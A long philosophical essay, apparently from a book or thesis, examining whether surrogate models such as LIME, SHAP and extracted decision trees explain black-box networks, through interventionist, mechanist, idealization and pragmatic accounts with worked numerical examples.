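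This search is easier than the biologists' was in one respect, because an engineer who has a network's weights can immediately read or overwrite any unit. Sigworth and Neher recorded single sodium channels almost thirty years after Hodgkin and Huxley published their equations. Working out which groups of units form a part is harder.

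## The interventionist view: knowing how outputs depend on inputs is already explaining

Interventionists hold that people can explain what a system does without knowing its parts, as long as they know what would have made the outcome different. The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known version of this view as a general account of causal explanation. The view directly supports the claim that surrogate models explain a network's outputs, because a surrogate shows how those outputs would change if the inputs changed.

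### Causes as difference-makers

Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, defines X as a cause of Y under certain background conditions if and only if some possible intervention on X, under those conditions, would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not change the chance of a storm, so the reading does not cause storms. Waiting for the needle to fall by itself would not test this, because the air pressure that moves the needle also affects the weather.

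An intervention is therefore a special kind of manipulation. Woodward's 2003 book gives four conditions for a manipulation I to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y:

1. I causes the change in X.
2. I works as a switch, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. I affects Y only through X, if at all.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route that bypasses X.

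A randomised drug trial comes close to this. A random draw, rather than the patients' own habits, decides who takes the drug. The draw is unrelated to how ill anyone was beforehand, and a placebo keeps it from affecting the result through the patients' expectations.

On this view, an explanation identifies factors that make a difference to an outcome, which lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An explanation is better if it lets people answer more of these questions. "Aspirin relieves headaches" covers taking the pill or not taking it, while a curve that relates dose to relief also covers half a pill and two pills. Woodward adds that people find explanations deeper when they cite a relation that remains stable when background conditions change. His example is the link between Huntington's disease and more than forty repeats of a short DNA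 sequence in one gene, which holds across very different environments and genetic backgrounds.

None of this requires knowing what happens inside the system. People knew that aspirin relieves headaches before they knew how. Woodward thinks finding the mechanism adds intermediate links between input and output, but each link is a relation of the same kind, in which changing one part would change the next. He therefore treats causation as more basic than mechanism, and mechanisms as causal relations that meet further conditions.

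Woodward also argues that a record of the process is not enough. In *Explanation*, he uses an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock in which a cue stick leaves blue chalk on a billiard ball and sets it moving. The ball hits a second ball and passes on both chalk and momentum. Someone could trace this process without a gap from the stick to the second ball and still not know that the momentum explains the second ball's motion and the chalk doesn't. They would also need to know that the second ball would have moved just the same without the chalk.

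### Queries to a network as interventions

Suppose an engineer changes the income on a loan application from 28,000 to 31,000, leaves everything else alone and runs the network again. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) finds that changes like this one meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention, apart from the references to causation, which he rejects. The engineer sets the value, so it no longer depends on what the applicant earns. The change can affect the output only through the function that the network implements, and the engineer can make sure that the change is unrelated to anything else in the system.

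Few other sciences allow such easy experiments. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same day, but an engineer can run the same network on both versions of an application. If the output changes, the altered input made the difference. A surrogate fitted to many such queries presents the results in a form people can read. The interventionist concludes that the surrogate explains the outputs, whatever happens inside the network. On this view, even the adding model of the two-out-of-three circuit explains the circuit's outputs, because it correctly predicts the effect of switching any input.

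The argument works only as far as the surrogate fits the results. Suppose a network approves applicants only if they have both a steady job and no missed payments. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares to the four possible combinations gives each feature a weight of ½, with a constant of −¼. For an applicant who has both, the surrogate implies that losing the job would lower the output by ½, but the network's output would drop from 1 to 0. The surrogate is wrong because a linear function cannot represent the rule, even though every query was a clean intervention.

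Woodward's account also leaves open how to describe the causes. The bank could be said to have refused the applicant because her income was 28,000, because it was below 30,000, or because her application was weak. Some philosophers have claimed that interventionism shows why the more abstract description is sometimes the best. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that it does not, because it places no effective constraints on the choice of variables. She concludes that it either cannot prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or favors explanations that are too abstract. The same problem affects surrogates, because whoever builds one chooses its features. Two surrogates with different features may both correctly answer what-if questions about their own features, and Woodward's definition of a cause does not determine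 which of them a loan applicant should get.

### The dispute with the mechanists

Mechanists seem to have to reject all this, and two interventionists, Woodward himself and Michael Rescorla, have used that against them. Woodward does so in *Explanation in Neurobiology*, a chapter published in 2017 and circulated earlier as a preprint (Woodward 2014), and Rescorla in a 2018 paper on psychology. They argue that, for a mechanist, a model explains something only if it describes the mechanism behind it. The ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas but describes no mechanism. So mechanists must deny that anyone can explain why a balloon expanded by citing the law and the fact that somebody heated the gas. Scientists give explanations like this all the time, so Woodward and Rescorla conclude that the mechanists are wrong.

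Rescorla's main example is a family of models in which the visual system combines the light reaching the eye with prior expectations to estimate what is in front of the viewer. We can use such a model to work out how a person's perception would have differed if the light, or her past experience, had been different. The models do not mention neurons. Woodward discusses network models that retrieve a whole memory from a fragment. These leave out most of the neural detail, but he thinks they may still be explanatory, provided they "accurately capture the dependency relations in real neural structures".

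Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reply that this misstates what mechanists believe. Following Wesley Salmon, they distinguish etiological explanations, which cite the causes that led up to something, from constitutive explanations, which show how the organised activities of a system's parts make up what the system does. For example, an etiological explanation of why kidneys regulate the concentration of the blood describes how kidneys evolved, while a constitutive one describes what the parts of a kidney do. Mechanists such as Craver and Kaplan accept both kinds, and their mapping requirement applies only to constitutive explanations.

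In Siegel and Craver's example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law helps explain the popping because it shows how the volume depended on the temperature. If she heated the gas from 20°C to 60°C at roughly constant pressure, its volume grew by about 14%, and with less heat it would have grown less. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates in symbols the fact they want explained. An answer would have to describe the molecules. Siegel and Craver compare answering with the law to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue".

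They think their critics confuse two problems, one with phenomenological laws and the other with phenomenological models. A phenomenological law states a regularity without saying what underlies it. Some of these laws only describe correlations. Low tide regularly precedes high tide but doesn't cause it, so citing the low tide doesn't explain the high tide. Other phenomenological laws, like the gas law, link causes to effects, and these can explain events. A phenomenological model leaves out a mechanism's parts, which is a defect only when someone offers the model as a constitutive explanation.

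This reply gives the interventionists much of what they wanted. Craver's earlier remark that phenomenal models do not explain sounded general, but the 2023 paper limits it to questions about how a system works. Siegel and Craver even adopt Woodward's account of causal relevance. They deny that it covers constitutive explanation as it stands, because Woodward designed it for cases in which one variable affects another, and a part is not related to its whole in that way.

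Woodward suggested to them that facts about the mechanism are among the conditions that must hold for the input-output generalisation to be true. They agree, but point out that there are many more such conditions than steps between input and output. A network cannot classify anything without electricity, for instance, but the power supply is not a step in the classification. So even once we know that an input-output relation depends on conditions inside the system, we still have to work out which of those conditions make up the mechanism.

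### Why the bank refused this applicant, and how the model classifies anyone

Suppose a bank's network refuses an applicant who earns 28,000. A local surrogate, checked against further queries, shows that the network would have approved her at any income above 30,000 if nothing else on the form had changed. By Siegel and Craver's standard, this is an etiological explanation of the refusal because it cites something that made a difference. It remains correct even if no part of the network compares income with 30,000.

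Suppose a regulator asks how the network manages to sort applicants. A global surrogate can specify precisely which applicants the network accepts and refuses, but that is the capacity the regulator wants explained. Páez counts the surrogate as an explanation, but on Siegel and Craver's view it only describes the capacity, as the gas law describes the behaviour of gases. The description is still useful because researchers looking for the mechanism need to know exactly what the mechanism does.

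The regulator might also ask why the threshold is near 30,000 and not 20,000. One way to answer is to look at how the network was developed. Buijsman gives the example of facial recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. The training images mostly showed people with light skin, and when developers made the data more representative, the gap shrank significantly. This kind of explanation identifies what caused a general feature of a system's behaviour, without making any claim about the system's parts. But a surrogate fitted to the finished network contains no information about the training data, so it cannot supply this kind of explanation either.

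The distinction therefore passes the test, although it does not exactly match the division between the outside and inside of a system. For example, the failed gate in the damaged circuit is an internal part and a cause of a single output, but a surrogate whose only variables are the inputs will leave it out.

### When the surrogate follows the wrong feature

The argument so far assumes that the surrogate records what happens when someone changes the inputs. Many surrogates are fitted only to existing cases, and then the argument can fail completely. Suppose a network $f$ has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and it outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the available data, a surrogate $g$ that outputs $x_2$ matches the network in every one of those cases.

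| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | In the data? | Network $f = x_1$ | Surrogate $g = x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

The surrogate has 100% fidelity on the data but is wrong about every intervention on $x_1$ alone. If we start from (0,0) and set $x_1$ to 1, the network's output rises to 1 while the surrogate's stays at 0. If we start from (1,1) and set $x_1$ to 0, the network's output falls while the surrogate's stays at 1. The surrogate is just as wrong about $x_2$, since it implies that changing $x_2$ would change the output, when the network ignores that input. In Siegel and Craver's terms, the surrogate is like the rule about tides. It fails even as an etiological explanation, so the interventionist must reject it just as the mechanist does.

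A larger data set of the same kind would not help. Any linear surrogate $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ whose weights add up to 1 fits these data perfectly, including one that gives each input a weight of ½. Woodward makes the general point in discussing Salmon's early attempt to define explanation through statistics. Air pressure, barometer readings and storms could show the same pattern of correlations whether the pressure caused both the reading and the storm, or the reading changed the pressure and the pressure caused the storm. So the correlations alone don't show which manipulations would work.

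With a network, the remedy is to run it on (1,0) and (0,1). Over all four inputs, the surrogate's fidelity drops to 50%. LIME can expose this kind of error because it deletes words independently. Other sampling methods may miss it. For example, Bastani and colleagues draw new inputs from an estimated distribution. If that estimate is accurate, $x_2$ will equal $x_1$ in the new inputs too, and thousands of extra samples won't correct the mistake.

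### Inputs that describe nobody

Separating the effects of two features that always go together requires inputs unlike any in the data. Suppose that $x_1$ records whether an applicant is over 40 and $x_2$ whether she was born more than 40 years ago. The input (1,0) describes no possible person. The network will still produce an output for it, which is a fact about the network, but it is less clear that this fact helps explain what happened to a real applicant.

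One network outputs $x_1$, a second outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and a third outputs 1 if either input is 1. The three agree on every real applicant and differ only on the impossible ones. A developer who plans to delete one of the two fields needs to know which network she has, but the applicant doesn't. She could never have had one feature without the other, so she can reasonably treat the two as a single factor.

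It would be different if the features went together by accident, as when everyone in the data who rents a home also happens to live in the same district. A tenant from another district could later apply, and a surrogate that relied on the wrong feature would mispredict a real decision. The surrogate's maker can apply Woodward's idea of stability by stating, before building it, the range of conditions under which its answers should hold, and then choosing inputs that cover that range.

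Unrealistic inputs can also distort the fidelity score. Suppose a researcher tests a surrogate on 1,000 altered applications, of which only 100 describe people who could exist. If the surrogate matches the network on all 900 unrealistic applications but only about half of the realistic ones, its fidelity is about 95%, even though it may accurately summarize only how the network treats applicants who could not exist.

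### Changing a field and changing the world

A correct answer about how an input affects the output can still mislead someone who wants to act on it. Suppose a network scores loan applicants by taking the average age of their credit cards in years and subtracting the number of cards, and approves anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant has five cards with an average age of 4 years, so she scores −1 and the bank refuses her. A perfectly faithful surrogate shows that with four cards, and nothing else changed, she would have scored 0 and got the loan.

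She therefore closes her oldest card, which she has had for 8 years. The other four average 3 years old, so her score is 3 − 4, which is still −1, and the bank refuses her again. The surrogate was right about the field on the form. But closing a card also affects the score by changing the average age, so it breaks Woodward's third condition and is not an intervention on that field alone. Advising her would require a model of how her actions change the whole form, which queries to the network cannot provide.

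An input can also affect the network's output without affecting the outcome the network predicts. An applicant who lies about her income changes the input and perhaps the decision, but she is no more likely to repay the loan. The surrogate explains why the network gave its output, but not why some people repay and others default, even if the network predicts this well. A user who reads "income matters" as a claim about borrowers has gone beyond what the queries tested.

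### If a trained model is a mathematical function

Buijsman accepts that outputs depend on inputs but denies that the dependence is causal. He argues that a trained model is a mathematical object, a function that an optimisation procedure fitted to data. It is also software, and several philosophers hold that software is abstract and distinct from any computer that runs it. If a chip fails and the machine prints the wrong answer, we say the machine malfunctioned, not that the function now has a different value. On this view, a function's argument does not cause its value, even though electrical states in the chip cause other electrical states.

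He replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, meaning that if the input had been $x'$ instead of $x$, the output would have been $y'$ instead of $y$. Such statements are awkward in pure mathematics, where "if 2 + 2 had been 5" describes something impossible, and some philosophers use impossible worlds to make sense of them. A trained model is a simpler case because one only has to apply the same function to another input, usually by running the program.

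Giving up causation makes it hard to say why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse, a problem much like the one with the flagpole and its shadow. Some tools start from the output an applicant wants and calculate the nearest input that would produce it. Given a precise enough measure of nearness, it may be true that if the output had been "approve", the income would have been just above 30,000. Yet the refusal does not explain the applicant's income. Buijsman answers that a program's instructions have an order. Any computer that runs the model must have the input before it can calculate the output, and overwriting the output during a run does not change the input. This answer is sensible, but as he acknowledges, it relies on the causal order of events in the machines that run the model.

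The change affects what makers of surrogates claim more than how they should test their surrogates. The surrogate that follows $x_2$ is still wrong, because $f$ does not depend on $x_2$. A maker who accepts Buijsman's view only has to defend a claim about the function, which she can check by calculation. To explain the bank's actual refusal, she must also claim that the computer ran the model correctly and that the bank acted on the result.

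Buijsman's view does not remove the question of how the network works, because he needs the order of the program's steps to give explanations a direction. The question would disappear if a trained model were nothing more than its function. A surrogate that matched it on every possible input would then be the same function, and there would be nothing else for it to get wrong. Buijsman even suggests that decision trees fitted to a black box could count as sketches of a mechanism, with mathematical operations in place of physical activities, because they offer simpler operations that give similar results. But similar results don't prove that the operations are similar, as the adding model of the two-out-of-three circuit shows.

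## The idealization view: a surrogate can be false and still explain

Scientists often explain things with models they know are false in some respects. Physicists imagine frictionless planes, and economists imagine perfectly rational buyers. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealization if it makes a model simpler or brings out what matters. On the idealization view, the differences between a surrogate and the network it models can be idealizations too. The surrogate could then explain one of the network's outputs even though it works differently and sometimes gives different answers.

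The view is a reply to critics who think nobody should explain black boxes this way. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She concluded, as Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs*, that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. She would replace them with models that people can read from the start, such as short decision trees, which she thinks are often about as accurate.

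Boris Babic and three co-authors made a related complaint in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). They argued that the reasons a surrogate gives for a prediction need not be the actual ones, much as a manager who rejects a candidate out of dislike may later cite a spelling mistake. People who accept such reasons wrongly think they understand the system better, which Babic and his co-authors called "ersatz understanding". In a later law review article, Babic and Cohen (2023) described the algorithms as "insincere-by-design".

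### The objection, premise by premise

Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it as follows:

1. Surrogates do not compute the same function as the target system.
2. Surrogates are imperfectly faithful, so they sometimes give different outputs.
3. If a surrogate differs from its target in both ways, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

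Taken literally, premise 1 adds nothing to premise 2, because two models with different outputs compute different functions. But Fleisher also describes the difference in premise 1 as a difference in algorithm, and on that reading the premises are independent. For example, the adding model of the two-out-of-three circuit uses a different algorithm from the circuit but matches all its outputs.

Fleisher accepts both premises. A readable model that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so people build surrogates only where some mismatch is likely. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to produce explanations that are both readable and faithful to the model's predictions. These proofs support premise 2 but have no bearing on how much someone can learn from an imperfect match.

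The conclusion that surrogates give people some genuine understanding, but not enough to be useful, is milder than what the critics wrote. Fleisher thinks this makes the objection stronger, since the milder claim is easier to defend and would still defeat the purpose of surrogates.

Fleisher rejects premise 3. Because the premise contains the word "probably", a single exception would not refute it, so he needs a whole class of models that work differently from their targets, predict them imperfectly and can still be expected to give people understanding. He finds this class in the idealized models of science.

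### What the ideal gas law leaves out

The ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, belongs to a model in which molecules are perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No real molecules are like that. The van der Waals equation corrects for both falsehoods:

$$\left(p + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

The constant $a$ represents the attraction between molecules and $b$ the space they occupy. With the standard constants for carbon dioxide, the van der Waals equation gives a pressure of 0.994 bar for one mole at 300 K in a 25-litre container, and the ideal gas law gives 0.998. In half a litre at the same temperature, the van der Waals equation gives 40.0 bar and the ideal gas law 49.9, which is about a quarter too high.

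Fleisher lists three benefits that idealizations bring. He also treats them as signs that a falsehood is an idealization and not just a mistake.

**Simplification.** The ideal gas law is easier to use than the van der Waals equation. For some targets, simplification is necessary, because nobody could follow a model of an economy that included everything that affects a recession.

An idealization can flag a factor as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value. When a reader who knows that gas molecules interact sees that the model sets their interaction to zero, she concludes that the interaction hardly affects the pressure under the conditions in question.

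An idealized model can focus on one causal pattern by leaving out other factors that make a difference but would obscure it. Fleisher takes an example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik about vampire bats, which have to feed every night. A bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. Biologists explain how this could evolve with a repeated game in which animals that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bats reproduce sexually and live in finite populations, and both facts affect which traits spread, but leaving them out makes the long-term benefit of sharing visible.

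These signs are not conclusive, and Fleisher admits that anyone can invent a very simple model that is obviously false. He thinks a good model should also have other virtues, such as agreement with the evidence and useful predictions.

### LIME as an idealized model

LIME fits a small linear model to a network's outputs for altered versions of one input, and it seems to bring all three benefits. A person could work through its equation by hand. It gives most features a weight of zero, and for pictures it greys out the patches that had little influence. It also concentrates on small changes to the input. Fleisher thinks this suits a loan applicant, who can do more with knowing that a slightly higher income would help than with knowing the effects of an enormous change to her existing loans.

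His best example of what people can learn this way is a classifier that was good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME highlighted the snow in the background, not the animals. Snow appeared with wolves in the training pictures, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut, and it would fail on pictures of wolves without snow or huskies in snow.

The linear model behind this finding is false, because the classifier does not add up a score for each patch of the picture. But the developers could see that they should not rely on the classifier without knowing how it detects snow. They could also check the finding, for instance by pasting snow behind a husky and running the classifier again. Such a check would be worthwhile because LIME shows which part of the picture matters, but not which property of that part. The patch may matter because it shows snow or just because it is white,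 and testing a picture of a wolf on pale sand would help to tell which.

Flagging works less well for LIME than for the gas law. Flagging depends on the reader recognising the zero as false, as a physicist does when a model leaves out the forces between molecules. A loan applicant doesn't know whether the network uses her postcode. If her report leaves it out, she will naturally conclude that it played no part. That may be true, but the postcode could also be missing because only a large change to it would matter, or because LIME had already reached its limit on the number of features. In either of those cases the network does use the postcode, but she couldn't learn that from the report.

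### A linear fit to a product

A small example shows what a local linear model gets right and wrong. Suppose the target system computes $f = x_1x_2$ and we want to explain its output at (1,1), which is 1. We sample four points placed symmetrically around it:

- at (1.1, 1.1), $f$ is 1.21;
- at (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), $f$ is 0.99;
- at (0.9, 0.9), $f$ is 0.81.

Raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 adds 0.22 to the output when $x_2$ is 1.1 and 0.18 when $x_2$ is 0.9. The average is 0.20 for a change of 0.2, so the least-squares fit gives $x_1$ a weight of 1. By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets 1. The four outputs average 1, which makes the constant −1, and the surrogate is $g = x_1 + x_2 - 1$.

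We can see what the surrogate leaves out by rewriting the product:

$$x_1x_2 = \underbrace{1 + (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1)}_{x_1 + x_2 - 1} + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1)$$

The last term is the interaction between the two inputs. Near (1,1) it is the product of two small numbers, so it is close to zero, much as the interactions between molecules are negligible in a thin gas.

| Point | Target $f = x_1x_2$ | Surrogate $g = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | Omitted interaction |
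|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Close to (1,1), the surrogate correctly shows that the two inputs matter equally and roughly how much, but at (3,3) it is badly wrong. The error depends on more than distance from (1,1). At (3,1) the surrogate is exactly right, because the interaction is zero whenever one input is 1. Someone who tested the surrogate by changing one input at a time from (1,1) would never find an error, and could then rely on it for an applicant who differs in both inputs.

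### How a user could know where the fit ends

Sullivan points out that physicists can use statistical mechanics to derive a more exact version of the ideal gas law, with as many correction terms as they like. At low pressure and high temperature these terms become vanishingly small, which justifies leaving them out. Physicists can also tell from the theory when the terms grow, so they know when to switch to another equation.

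We could do the same for the product only because we already had its formula. People build surrogates for networks whose formula is too complicated to use this way. Fleisher discusses a version of this difference in a note. The gas law follows from a more complex model as a special case, while a LIME model does not. He replies that the philosopher Michael Strevens, whose account of flagging he uses, accepts idealizations that don't follow from a more complex model in this way. That may justify calling LIME's falsehoods idealizations, but the user still doesn't know how far to trust them.

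She can't learn this from the weights either. If we take the four samples $(1 \pm h, 1 \pm h)$, the least-squares fit is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ for every $h$. It accounts for a share $2/(2+h^2)$ of the variation in $f$, which is 99.5% when $h$ is 0.1, 67% when $h$ is 1 and 33% when $h$ is 2. A very good surrogate and a very poor one can therefore have identical weights, so she also needs to see how well the surrogate fits and the range over which the fit was measured.

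Fleisher answers the general worry by saying that scientists are in much the same position, because they too must judge models of things they cannot understand in any other way. But networks are much easier to experiment on than bats, so a surrogate's maker who lacks a theory can still find its limits by testing it, and has little excuse not to. Testing takes more work as features are added, since 20 features form 190 pairs that might interact.

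### Sullivan's test for idealizations

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood is not the problem in itself, but she thinks he shows only that LIME aims at idealization, not that it succeeds. An idealization can fail by distorting what people want to learn from the model. For example, in 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution that let deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This saved computing time but shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the institute later removed the limit.

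Her framework, whose name stands for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'", has four stages:

1. **Purpose.** The makers decide what the explanation is for. Understanding a decision and getting it reversed may require different things. If an applicant's sex made the biggest difference, advice on what she can change will leave it out, and nobody should present that advice as the reason for the refusal.
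2. **Practice.** They choose a kind of idealization that suits the purpose and justify it. Sullivan works with Strevens's minimalist idealization, which looks for the fewest factors that make the difference and distorts only the others.
3. **Ideals and rules.** They state the values behind the practice, here simplicity and isolating difference-makers, and turn them into rules that a surrogate can pass or fail.
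4. **Presentation to users.** They check that users understand the explanation's purpose and limits. Physicists know where the gas law is false, but most people who receive a LIME report know little about machine learning.

Most of her argument against existing methods concerns the rules. She considers three, which in the notation for a target $f$ and a surrogate $g$ are:

- **Map:** $f(x) = g(x)$ for every input $x$.
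- **Elimination:** $f(X - Y) = f(X)$ for every set $Y$ of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. Here $X$ is the full set of input features, so removing the supposedly irrelevant ones must leave the decision unchanged.
- **Prob:** $P(\text{rule}(x)) > t$ for every input $x$. This relaxes either of the other rules, so that it only has to hold with a probability above some threshold $t$.

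Map is the same as perfect fidelity over all inputs. It requires the outputs to agree but doesn't require the surrogate to pick out the right features. If Map is applied only to existing data, even the surrogate that followed the wrong one of two duplicated features will pass. That surrogate also has Fleisher's three marks, since it is simple, gives one feature a weight of zero and focuses on a single pattern. But it fails elimination because it ignores the only feature the network uses.

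Elimination is closer to what a user wants to know, and it can hold for one decision and fail for another. It is harder to apply than it looks, because a tester has to remove features in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose a network approves an applicant who has a steady job and a guarantor, and would have approved her with either one. Removing only one of them changes nothing, but removing both leads to a refusal. Ten supposedly irrelevant features can be removed in 1,023 combinations. The tester must also decide what removal means, because a loan network needs some number in the income field. A surrogate that treats every feature as relevant passes automatically, so elimination also needs a rule that limits how many features count as relevant.

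How low the threshold in prob can be depends on the purpose. If elimination holds for 80% of decisions, a developer looking for faults like the snow will probably still find them. But out of every 1,000 refused applicants, 200 would get an explanation that omits something that mattered in their case. Sullivan suspects that 0.8 is too low for a claim about causes, and notes that people may want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one.

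### SHAP and the features it can miss

Sullivan applies her rules to LIME and to SHAP, the other widely used method of this kind, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It treats the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. As *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes it, SHAP measures how the prediction changes when a feature joins the others, and averages this over all combinations:

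$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the network's average output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest take values from a background data set. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the features could be added. KernelSHAP, a common version, estimates Shapley values by weighted least squares (*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, 2026), so it too fits a linear surrogate.

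For the product at (3,3), with (1,1) as the background, the output is 1 with neither feature, 3 with either one alone and 9 with both. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output by 2, and adding it second raises it by 6, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 4. The value for $x_2$ is also 4. Together with the starting value of 1, they add up to 9, whereas the linear fit around (1,1) gave 5. But SHAP divides the interaction equally between the two features without showing that there is one, so a user could easily think that returning $x_1$ to 1 would lower the output by 4, when it would actually fall by 6, from 9 to 3.

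In other cases, SHAP gives a value of 0 to features the network uses. Suppose a shop's network flags an order as suspicious when exactly one of the billing and delivery addresses is abroad. It does not flag a customer's order with both addresses abroad, or any of the background orders, which have both addresses at home. SHAP replaces the background addresses with the customer's one at a time. Replacing the billing address first raises the output from 0 to 1, and replacing it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. Its SHAP value is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, and the delivery address gets 0 for the same reason.

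If we replace either address with a home address, the network flags the order, yet a user reading the explanation would conclude that the addresses didn't affect the decision. The explanation therefore fails elimination, even though SHAP's total equals the network's output for this customer. This failure results from averaging and requires no manipulation.

Sullivan's own case against LIME and SHAP is less direct. Measured agreement between surrogates and their targets is too low to satisfy map. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination, but she cites Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020), who built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature. She infers that the methods do not follow elimination reliably and probably also distort features that make a difference. The Slack result shows that the methods can fail, but it does not measure how often ordinary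 explanations fail.

Researchers have since come closer to testing this. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) takes the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest and scores how necessary and how sufficient each one is for the output. If the rankings are good, both scores should fall down the list. This checks whether the highlighted features matter, which elimination does not. Testing the features near the bottom would still be worthwhile, because both addresses in the shop example would be there.

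Sullivan suggests that a group of surrogates might succeed where one fails. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions because each captures something the other misses. In the shop example, if LIME gave nearly all its weight to the order itself and to versions with one address changed, it would fit $2 - x_1 - x_2$, where each $x$ is 1 for an address abroad. Both addresses would have a weight of −1, and a developer who compared this with SHAP's zeros would have good reason to look for an interaction. Sullivan warns that someone must decide how to weigh conflicting models, and that several explanations at once may confuse an ordinary user.

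### How far the defence covers surrogates in use

Fleisher could reply that Sullivan's standard is stricter than his. Minimalist idealization can distort only factors that make no difference, while his bat example leaves out factors that do make a difference. A surrogate can therefore fail elimination and still be an idealization in his sense, if what it omits would distract from the pattern its user cares about. This reply is fair when a bank leaves out a feature that the applicant could affect only through a drastic change. It doesn't work for SHAP in the shop example, because the two addresses are the whole pattern.

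His conclusion is about what is possible in principle. He concedes that LIME and SHAP may differ on which features matter most, that people can manipulate some of the methods, and that successful uses may be relatively rare at present. His argument defeats premise 3 as a general claim, since a model can give people understanding even if it is false and works differently from the network. A particular LIME or SHAP report needs further support from tests on the network it describes.

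LIME fits its weights to the network's actual responses, so it is no coincidence when the words or patches it highlights turn out to influence the output. Critics sometimes overstate the opposite case. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports their objection that any match between an explanation and the black box's reasoning is a matter of chance. This is fair if "reasoning" means the network's internal steps.

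Developers have the strongest case for using surrogates as they are. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that LIME and SHAP can already help them check whether a classifier's decisions are morally and socially acceptable. A developer who sees that race has a high weight can change that field and rerun the network. If the surrogate was wrong, she loses only a few minutes. A report that shows no problem is much weaker evidence. The 2025 defence itself cites a study that found explanations may fail to reveal a system's reliance on a spurious correlation, so the snow case does not show that LIME would have caught every such shortcut.

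The danger is greatest when the network's owner wants to hide something. LIME and SHAP both run the network on inputs that may not resemble any real case, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* describes how an adversary can exploit this to make a biased model's explanations look harmless. A lender could build a network that discriminates against real applicants but treats the explainer's generated inputs fairly. The analogy with science doesn't help here, because gases don't change their behaviour when physicists measure them. An auditor would have to test the explanation on realistic applications.

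Applicants are also at a disadvantage because they usually cannot run the network. The same 2026 paper reports earlier research in which grouping ages into bands changed the importance SHAP assigned to features, even when the trained classifier stayed the same. It concludes that someone who receives an explanation cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact of such choices. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. That is true if the bank gives the applicant only that explanation. If the bank must also rerun the network with the disputed feature changed and disclose the result, she can use the surrogate to choose which feature to dispute and then challenge the decision itself.

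The discussion so far concerns what a surrogate shows about a network. Scientists who train networks on data often hope to learn about the world as well, which Sullivan treats as a separate question with its own standards. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not together justify a claim about how the phenomenon being modeled is structured. The explanation can suggest hypotheses, but they need support from outside the model.

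## The pragmatic view: a surrogate is judged by what it lets its users do

Fleisher and Sullivan disagree about how good surrogates are, but both ask whether a surrogate explains. On the pragmatic view, it matters more whether a surrogate helps its users understand the network, judged by what they can then do. Páez has developed this view in detail. He thinks a patient has gained some understanding if she can use a small decision tree to work out what a classifier would predict for her in other circumstances, whether or not the tree counts as an explanation.

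### Models of models

Páez calls the simplest surrogates "toy surrogate models", after the toy models of science. The Lotka–Volterra model, for example, represents predators and prey with two equations. It is a model of the animals, as is any far more detailed model ecologists may have, whereas a toy surrogate is a model of another model. The classifier it describes usually picks up useful correlations but isn't designed to uncover causes, and the surrogate presents those correlations in a simpler form. This only works if users recognise the features, such as age or a diagnosis.

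He gives three examples:

- Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest, a classifier that combines many trees. It sorted patients into high and low risk of type II diabetes.
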